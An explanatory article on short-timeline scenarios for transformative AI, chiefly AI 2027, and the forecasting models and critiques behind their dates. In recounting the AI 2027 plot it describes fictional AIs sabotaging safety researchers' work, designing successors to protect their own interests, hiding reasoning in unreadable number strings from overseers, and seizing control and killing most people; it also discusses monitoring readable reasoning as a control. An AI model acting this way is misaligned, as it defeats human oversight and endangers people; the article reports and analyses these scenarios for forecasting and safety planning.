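# Short-timeline scenarios for transformative AI, and how people judge whether events are keeping pace with them

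## What a short timeline is, and how a scenario differs from a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People have a short timeline if they put substantial probability on its arrival within a few years. A scenario is one concrete, dated story of how events could go, so it has to pick a single date where a forecast can spread probability over many.

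The best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's coding in early 2027 and its research by that summer, then reaches superintelligence by December. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and humans narrowly keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario. Eli Lifland, a co-author, worked on the scenario's timeline forecasts.

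### What the forecasters are dating

Two people who give dates for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) may mean different things by the term. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the write-up of a forecasting model, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Because "AGI" is ambiguous in this way, the group mostly avoids it and dates narrower milestones.

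The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's definition is more exact. The AI must match what all the company's present coders would produce without AI, while using 5% of the company's computing power.

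Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments to run and what to make of the results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill as well as coding ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

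AC and SAR concern work inside AI companies, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive task. Under the model's definition, such an AI could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time, if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. When the group uses the term AGI, it now means TED-AI.

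Superintelligence lies further out. The AI must exceed the best human by twice the margin by which the best human exceeds the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters measure the margins in standard deviations of human skill, *s*:

*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median))

If the best professional is 3 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence starts at 9 standard deviations above it. This defines the term, but superintelligence seems hard to test for, because no human population has members that far above the median to compare with.

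These definitions have changed, which makes old and new dates hard to compare. The 2025 forecasts began from a "superhuman coder". In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) required the company to be able to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it had researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. AC is easier to reach. The newer dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they had not made clear before. If a government slowed the companies down, a missed date would not count against the forecasters.

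### Why automated research comes first

Unlike skill at law or medicine, skill at AI research lets AI produce better AI, which is then better at the research. Forecasters with short timelines expect this loop to extend AI's abilities from coding to everything else. They call the period from automated research to superintelligence the takeoff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrated on software because a company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. They measured AI's effect with a progress multiplier, where 5 means that one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. Their superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but they gave it a multiplier of only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results.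 For their version of SAR, which also chooses the experiments, they guessed 25. On those guesses, a step in AI research ability that would take human researchers 19 years takes a few months.

The multiplier covers only algorithms. In a note to the scenario's text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power. Making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast would therefore speed up overall progress by about a quarter.

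The loop speeds up only if AI's research taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas getting harder to find. With the median settings of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, it doesn't. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Even without an explosion driven by taste, more computing power and better coding could still produce a slower takeoff. Someone who doubts that the loop will speed up can agree with the AI Futures Project about when coding will be automated and still expect TED-AI decades later.

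### Mode, median and percentile

Forecasts of this kind are nearly always skewed to the right, meaning that the later dates are more spread out than the earlier ones. A milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, but shortages of chips, money, data or ideas could delay it for decades. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, while the last two are more than fifty years apart.

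Here is an invented forecast with that shape, made at the start of 2027.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 11% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 6% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | |

The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028, with a 15% chance. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2031. This forecaster can consistently call 2028 the most likely year and still put an 85% chance against it.

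Percentiles describe how fast a story is relative to the forecast. If the 15% for 2028 is spread evenly over the months, the total chance of having reached the milestone rises to 20% around the end of August. A story in which the milestone arrives then is at the 80th percentile of speed, meaning the forecaster gives an 80% chance to something slower. So a story can have the milestone arrive in the most likely year and still be much faster than the forecaster expects.

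Skew also means that estimating takeoff speed from the gap between two published medians will usually make takeoff look too slow. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland pointed out that his medians for AC and TED-AI were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The medians of long-tailed waits do not add up to the median of the total wait. For example, if two independent waits each have an even chance of ending within a year and an exponential tail, the median of their total is about 2.4 years, not two.

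### Three meanings of a fast scenario

"Fast scenario" can mean the path its author thinks most likely, a fast outcome the author thinks plausible but less likely than not, or a bad case that someone picks for planning. A late milestone counts differently against each.

A most-likely path is biased towards speed. Any particular war, crash or technical dead end is improbable, so an author who always writes down the most likely next event leaves them all out. Lifland said on the podcast that if something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome every month is that it doesn't happen. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 52%. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, called the scenario unrealistically smooth for this reason. It put the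 loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story but around 2030 or 2031 in the median story, and predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

An author who writes a story from the fast tail of their forecast expects events to move more slowly than the story does. If the author gives events a 20% chance of moving that fast and is well calibrated, about four in five such stories will turn out too fast, so one missed date is weak evidence of bad judgement.

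A planning case only has to be likely enough to be worth preparing for. An army that rehearses for an invasion has not made a mistake if the invasion never comes. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their work to the American military's gaming of Taiwan scenarios, but they also wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so they can't defend it as only a planning exercise if events go another way.

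Judged by its date, *AI 2027* was mainly a most-likely path, but it was also a fast-tail story. In a note added to the foreword in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. On launch day, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He said the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

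The rest of the scenario varies in how likely its authors thought it was. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The scenario places it in December 2027. The authors thought the year's advances could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster than they wrote them. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals they chose for their AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, since the story needed some goals and any specific choice would have been unlikely.

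### The title as a prediction

Few readers of AI 2027 looked into how its scenario differed from a forecast. The title included a year, and the AI Futures Project's page of supporting research introduced the timelines forecast with the words "AI 2027 predicts AIs with superhuman coding ability in 2027". Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the name had helped focus attention on dates more than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median.

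Problems arose when the group published its new model, with later dates, at the end of 2025. The Guardian began its report, which also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent also wrote of a "doom timeline", but quoted Kokotajlo's correction: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

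AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which described three kinds of error in the articles. Some implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027. Several compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings, which made the change look bigger than it was. Several also credited Kokotajlo with the dates on the model's website, which then came from Lifland's settings.

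On a like-for-like basis, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The most likely year (the mode) had moved less, and on AXRP Lifland still put it around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but wrong about the starting point and about how sure anyone had been. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or new modes prominently. In the comments on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group said it had written to every publication and that the one that replied denied any error.

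The dates have since moved earlier again. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

AI companies also give dates without saying how likely they are. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, pointed out in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that it was unclear how likely Anthropic thought its early-2027 date was, though some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50%. In the November 2026 headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", where "may" could mean anything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

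### What people decide by these dates

People act on these numbers. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. Lifland believes that many people now entering AI safety came to it through *AI 2027*, and hopes the scenario helps those who find it convincing decide what to work on first. The AI Futures Project has moved from forecasts to policy. In August 2026 it proposed ways to pace American AI development, and in September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause in AI development that November, after concluding that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

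The number that matters depends on the decision. In the invented forecast above, a student starting a five-year degree in January 2027 should look at the 50% chance that the milestone arrives before graduation. For a government whose safeguards take two years to build, the 25% chance by the end of 2028 may be reason enough to start, even though the median is three years later. Lifland gives a related reason for concentrating on fast takeoffs, which is that a slow takeoff would leave time to respond later. That is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff more likely.

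## How fast scenarios are written

Some forecasters write a scenario by starting from the present, extending its trends by a few months, working out what companies and governments would do next, and repeating. Kokotajlo worked this way alone in 2021 and with a team for *AI 2027*. Other writers have started from a growth curve, an outcome they want or a case they fear. The starting point affects what a reader can infer from the scenario.

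### Writing forward from the present

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that most authors write backwards, picking an ending and arranging events to reach it. He wanted his story to run from past to future, as reality does, so he wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took 2022 as given, and continued this way to 2026. He had planned to go on until superintelligence, extinction or utopia, but he admitted in a note that Manuel reposted that he "chickened out".

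In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo tried to write the most plausible story he could at that level of detail. This is a modest standard, because the most plausible story available can still be improbable. He conceded that many steps seemed implausible to him and that he kept them because he could think of nothing better. He posted one copy, kokotajlod (2021), under the longer title *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The word "median" is loose here because whole histories, unlike dates or revenue figures, can't be ranked from low to high.

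For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues again began with the present and wrote one period at a time. For the period through 2026, they mostly extended straight lines on charts of computing power, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025, and data centres that will soon allow 10²⁸.

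Trend lines don't show what a government will do, so AI 2027 also depends on judgments about how each party would respond. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's leaders are falling behind and think they can steal OpenBrain's best model, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. Instead of stealing the current model, they wait and steal its successor in February 2027. AI 2027 also drew on feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of companies or governments and act out a crisis.

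Many of the story's figures come from short calculations. OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, and a footnote calculates the cost: 20,000 full-time workers × 2,000 hours a year × $100 an hour = $4 billion a year. The file size given for the stolen model is wrong. The model has 5 trillion parameters at half precision, which normally means two bytes each, so the file should be 10 terabytes, not 2.5. At the transfer speed the authors assume, the correction adds about five minutes to the theft and changes nothing else in the plot. Figures like this make a story look better supported than it is, because the outcome doesn't depend on them.

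Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the preface to the print version that they wrote through to an ending, threw the draft away and started again many times, until they had a scenario they thought was plausible. Rewriting is a good way to remove contradictions, but they judged for themselves when the scenario was plausible enough to stop, so a mistaken assumption that they all shared could have survived every draft.

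### The story of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, each of which helps to build the next. The last column of the table gives its progress multiplier.

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research and releases it to the public | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which never stops training, is nearly as good as top human experts at research engineering | 3x |
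| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding, with 200,000 copies matching 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed | 4x |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10x |
| August 2027 | The White House draws up plans for attacks on Chinese data centres | 25x |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human | 50x |

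China pools its AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its chips at one site. OpenBrain earns $35 billion that year, the American stock market rises 30%, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI and releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

If each multiplier holds until the next one in the table, the first nine months of 2027 contain more than nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress, two-thirds of it in August and September. The authors wrote that their forecast was much less well grounded after 2026, because AI's own contribution then starts to change the trends they had been extending. By October 2027 in the scenario, they were guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than people, which they compared to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player.

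The story splits at that point. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. By the end of 2028, AI-directed factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces both with a single successor, and in mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

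In the slowdown ending, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the United States centralises its computing power and brings outside researchers into OpenBrain. The company returns to models that reason in text, which lets people catch bad intentions as they appear. It ends up with a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and officials, and the United States offers China resources in space in return for cooperation.

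AI 2027 has two endings, which its authors wrote in different ways. They reached the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible at each step. For the slowdown ending, they started from an outcome in which humans stay in control and asked what would most likely lead to it. Kokotajlo had objected to this kind of backwards writing in 2021. The slowdown ending therefore shows roughly what survival might require, but very little about how likely survival is. The authors did not recommend it as a plan.

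### Extending a curve

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, built the argument of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* around a single quantity. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Aschenbrenner counted it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that hardware and algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year:

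0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 10,000 in four years

He also added what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to think. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job, and that automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

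An argument like this has few parts, and anyone can check each year whether the line is still straight. Its weak point is the step from orders of magnitude to jobs. The curve shows how much effective compute a 2027 model would have, but only the comparison with schoolchildren suggests that this amount is enough to replace a researcher. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts, such as the American government taking charge of the AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, don't come from the curve. They are the same sort of guesswork as the political forecasts in *AI 2027*, with fewer intermediate steps for a critic to examine.

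### Describing a path the authors recommend

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presented in its announcement as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

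The method is still to ask what would happen next, with one exception. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves as they really would and cheats when it benefits them. The authors could stipulate that an American president offers a deal, but they had to give reasons why China would accept it. They argue that China shares many of America's worries and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

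Some of the numbers in this scenario do determine what happens. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. They assume that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train a dangerous military AI, and calculate that this secret project would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The slowdown therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. If inspectors could find only 90% of the chips, the two countries would presumably have less time.

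*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles in size each year and only 8% of Americans still have paying jobs by the mid-2030s. The 2040 date is flexible. Alexander wrote that the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them wait.

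If the two governments never make such a deal, that won't count against the authors as forecasters. They could still be wrong about how China would respond to an offer, but nobody will find out unless the United States makes one.

### Planning for a bad case

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn asked what AI companies should do if very capable AI arrives soon. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He considered a scenario in which an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He called this plausible, a much weaker claim than calling it the most likely outcome.

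Hobbhahn was deliberately pessimistic about the help that would be available. One commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't react in time, which leaves most of the work to the companies. Hobbhahn also didn't count on a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend. His essential measures include keeping models' reasoning readable to people and monitoring it. His second-tier measures include gradually improving existing training methods.

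Assumptions like these are sensible in a plan, because a plan that works without government help or a breakthrough should also work with them. But their use in a plan doesn't show that the case is likely. Suppose preparing for it costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of the case is above 1%, so a planner would write the same plan at 5% as at 60%.

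Hobbhahn was less pessimistic about security. In his default case, the American government makes protecting the leading project a clear priority. Another commenter noted that Google's security at the time, by its own published framework, fell short of the level that resists ordinary insiders. A planner who wanted a worst case would have assumed security that weak at the start.

Pessimistic assumptions can also mislead planners. The first commenter worried that by assuming governments would not intervene, Hobbhahn had excluded work that might lead them to do so. A third commenter objected to his statement that any plan without the essential measures would "very likely yield catastrophically bad results". Taken literally, that statement applies even to a company that kept its models' reasoning readable and monitored it but skipped the other controls. It is a prediction, and assumptions made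 for cautious planning are not evidence for it.

### Acting out a future job

In March 2026, Thomas Kwa (2026) ran a smaller exercise at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities and dangers of AI systems. Three of Kwa's colleagues spent two hours pretending to do their own jobs with AIs that didn't exist yet. The imaginary AIs had a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning they could complete half of the well-specified tasks that take a skilled person that long. They could complete 80% of those that take 40 hours. Real AIs at the time had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Kwa expected AIs like the imaginary ones within 12 to 18 months.

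Each 15-minute turn represented half a working day, and the players got through two simulated days. They recorded what they and their AIs were doing each hour in a shared spreadsheet. Kwa acted as game master and decided how well the AIs did on tasks whose results were hard to check. The rest of the world stayed as it was in February 2026, so the players still had to wait for emails and for experiments to run.

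Most of the participants guessed that they had done three to five times as much as they would have with the AIs of the day. Kwa used the lower figure to work out a rule of thumb. The horizon had grown about 17-fold, and 17 to the power of 0.39 is about 3, so

speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

By this rule, doubling the time horizon makes people about 31% faster. With the upper guess of 5, the exponent would be 0.57 and doubling the horizon would make people 48% faster. Kwa warned against relying on these numbers, since the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and other teams would get different results.

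The game was more informative about delays. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days, with the AIs working for only about 8 hours. The rest of the time is spent running experiments, paying people to check tasks, waiting for access to a company's unreleased model and getting comments from reviewers. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, thought AIs could shorten some of these delays by predicting what a reviewer would say, so that people would ask for a real review only when a draft was ready.

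The delays might be different at an AI company. Kwa expected some organisations to be under enormous competitive pressure to cut review times and speed up experiments, and he wanted to run a version of the game about AI research. *AI 2027* allows for waiting, which is why a huge workforce of superhuman coders only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress in March 2027. But it describes an imagined company, OpenBrain, while Kwa's players knew their own jobs, and nobody involved in either the scenario or the game had any experience of the AIs.

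### Does more detail make a story less likely?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the story "a work of fiction, not a work of science". It reminded him of a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and most people then judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. In symbols,

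P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Each event an author adds to a scenario can only lower the chance that the whole scenario comes true. But vivid detail makes a scenario easier to picture, and people tend to think a scenario is likely when they can picture it easily.

Marcus estimated the odds of the *AI 2027* scenario by supposing that it needed eight unlikely things to happen. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity, which makes the total about 4 in 100 billion. The total is that low mainly because he assumed independence. Each step's chance should be estimated given the steps before it, and in *AI 2027* the early steps help to cause the later ones. For example, an AI that can do all of a company's coding makes automated research much more likely. If each of the eight steps had an 80% chance given the ones before, the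 total would be 17%, and at 50% it would be 0.4%. Marcus had no data behind his 5%, but *AI 2027* has no published chain of probabilities for the whole story either.

It also matters which claim the product is supposed to test. The chance that every event in *AI 2027* happens as written is close to zero, and its authors said they were depicting one of many possible futures. The chance of superintelligence by 2030 could be much higher, since it could come about in many ways, with or without a Chinese theft or a 6–4 vote. In the story, for example, Agent-3 stops reasoning in text and passes itself long strings of numbers that people can't read. The authors wrote that if this doesn't happen, something with a similar effect might. They also conceded that if AIs were still reasoning in readable English when they automated research, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would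 be more optimistic. Whether AIs reason in readable text therefore affects the story's ending much more than the date superintelligence arrives.

Marcus's argument about delays was stronger. The events come in sequence, so if one is late, everything after it is late too. But his example has held up poorly. He doubted that AI agents would greatly help AI research by the end of 2025 and expected them to remain buggy demonstrations for years. Coding agents quickly came into wide use in early 2026, as Astral Codex Ten noted when introducing Plan A.

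Marcus also complained that each new Agent simply appears, with no account of how anyone could build it. That isn't quite fair, because AI 2027 describes a known training method for Agent-3, in which a model uses extra computing power to find better answers and engineers then train a new model to reach those answers with less computing power. Marcus made a better point about the data this requires. Companies can generate maths and coding problems automatically and check the answers, but nobody can check a made-up answer about how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. AI 2027 assumes that models will be good enough at judging such work by 2027, and anyone who doubts this has a good reason to expect a slower takeoff outside maths and coding.

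Marcus feared that the story would speed up the race it warned about, by helping AI companies raise money and by encouraging hawks in Washington and Beijing. Contrary to his claim, the possibility of working with China does come up in the story. American diplomats discuss an arms control treaty in August 2027, and in the race ending the President turns down China's offer of large concessions in exchange for a pause.

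The authors defend detail because it exposes questions an abstract forecast would miss, and because concrete predictions let people check later who was right. Some evidence supports the first claim. In the comments on the Plan A announcement, a reader asked why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how dangerous they are in the story. This is a good question, and it would be hard to raise about a forecast that gives only a date. The AI Futures Project did its own checking in February 2026, when it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025.

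In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that anyone who later used his errors against him should first produce their own story from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. Astral Codex Ten credited him with getting most of his story right, despite misses such as a wave of AI propaganda that didn't materialise. His challenge has some force against critics who never commit to anything. But it is the wrong test for a sceptic who thinks nobody can forecast in that much detail. Such a sceptic should answer with a wide range of dates, and can be right without writing a story.

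None of this answers the conjunction objection, because a story can be worth writing, and even worth grading, without being likely. One remedy is to write several scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for policymakers to test their assumptions against, and the European think tank CFG had independent experts review its drafts. Readers are less likely to mistake one scenario for the forecast when there are several, but they still can't tell how likely each one is unless it comes with a probability. *AI 2027* gives its probabilities in a separate supplement on timelines. Marcus thought the supplement was thoughtful and used it to argue against the main text. By his reading, only one of its three forecasts gave superhuman coding even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

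## The models that put dates on the milestones

The supplement that Marcus used to criticize *AI 2027* is one of several models that work in roughly the same way. A forecaster picks a measure that rises as AI improves, estimates its current level and growth rate, decides what level would count as the milestone, and calculates when the measure will reach it. The milestone level is always a guess, because nobody has seen the AI in question.

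For decades, forecasters dated AGI by extrapolating computing power toward a target based on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's current model, recounts this history. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model added AI's help with research and gave 2040. With newer figures for computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, so updating the inputs alone moved its forecast about a decade earlier.

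The *AI 2027* forecasters switched from comparisons with the brain to benchmarks because they thought AI's measured performance had become better evidence by 2025.

### Extending the time horizon

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated the arrival date of the superhuman coder, a milestone the group later replaced with the easier Automated Coder. The simpler of their two methods was based on the growth of METR's time horizon. They started from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in March 2025 could complete 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. They assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024, which had few data points.

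Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real company work and timed against the best programmers, but he raised his estimate to 10 years to allow for the differences between that measure and METR's tests. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

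Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings. If growth is exponential, each doubling takes as long as the last, so all 16.3 take 73 months and finish in April 2031. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to doublings that get slower.

Superexponential growth of this kind has an odd property. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

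*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … + *Tr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

When *r* is below 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into a total time of *T*/(1 − *r*). With *T* at 4.5 months and *r* at 0.9, that is 45 months, so the curve goes to infinity in December 2028.

| Growth from March 2025 | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years | Becomes infinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
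| Exponential | December 2028 | April 2031 | Never |
| Superexponential | August 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about the required horizon changes the projected date by more than two years on the exponential curve and by about eight months on the superexponential curve.

These dates come from the horizon alone. The full calculation also adds four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release, and accounts for AI speeding up its own development. With every input at Lifland's median, it gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth. AI's help therefore brought the date forward by roughly a year and a half in the first case and nearly three years in the second. When the forecasters drew the inputs at random from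 their ranges thousands of times, Lifland's median date was August 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which he and Jurkovic called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Human experts typically scored 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. Then they listed the ways a real job is harder than the benchmark and estimated how many months each would take to overcome at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

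| What AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
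| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The largest disagreement is about working without feedback. Lifland admitted that progress on tidy, checkable tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. For his estimate, he guessed three ranges and had OpenAI's o3-mini multiply them. He used the result, 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought "seems roughly right".

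After allowing for AI's help, this method gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters then adjusted for factors the models left out and arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033. Lifland's adjustment was the largest because he expected most of the missing factors to cause delays.

### How much the curve's shape decides

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of this model. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes and replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025).

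The central objection was to the superexponential curve. The curve goes to infinity after a time *T*/(1 − *r*), which depends on neither the present horizon nor the required one. titotal pointed out that the date would be the same even if AI in 2025 could manage only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds. Such an AI would need 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. By the formula, these would take 44 of the 45 months, and the AI would go from 15 minutes to infinity in the last one.

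Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is, not on the calendar date. If a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months to double, a 15-nanosecond horizon should take far longer, so the whole curve should shift to the right. Under their rule, the AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon needs 16 years for its first doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon.

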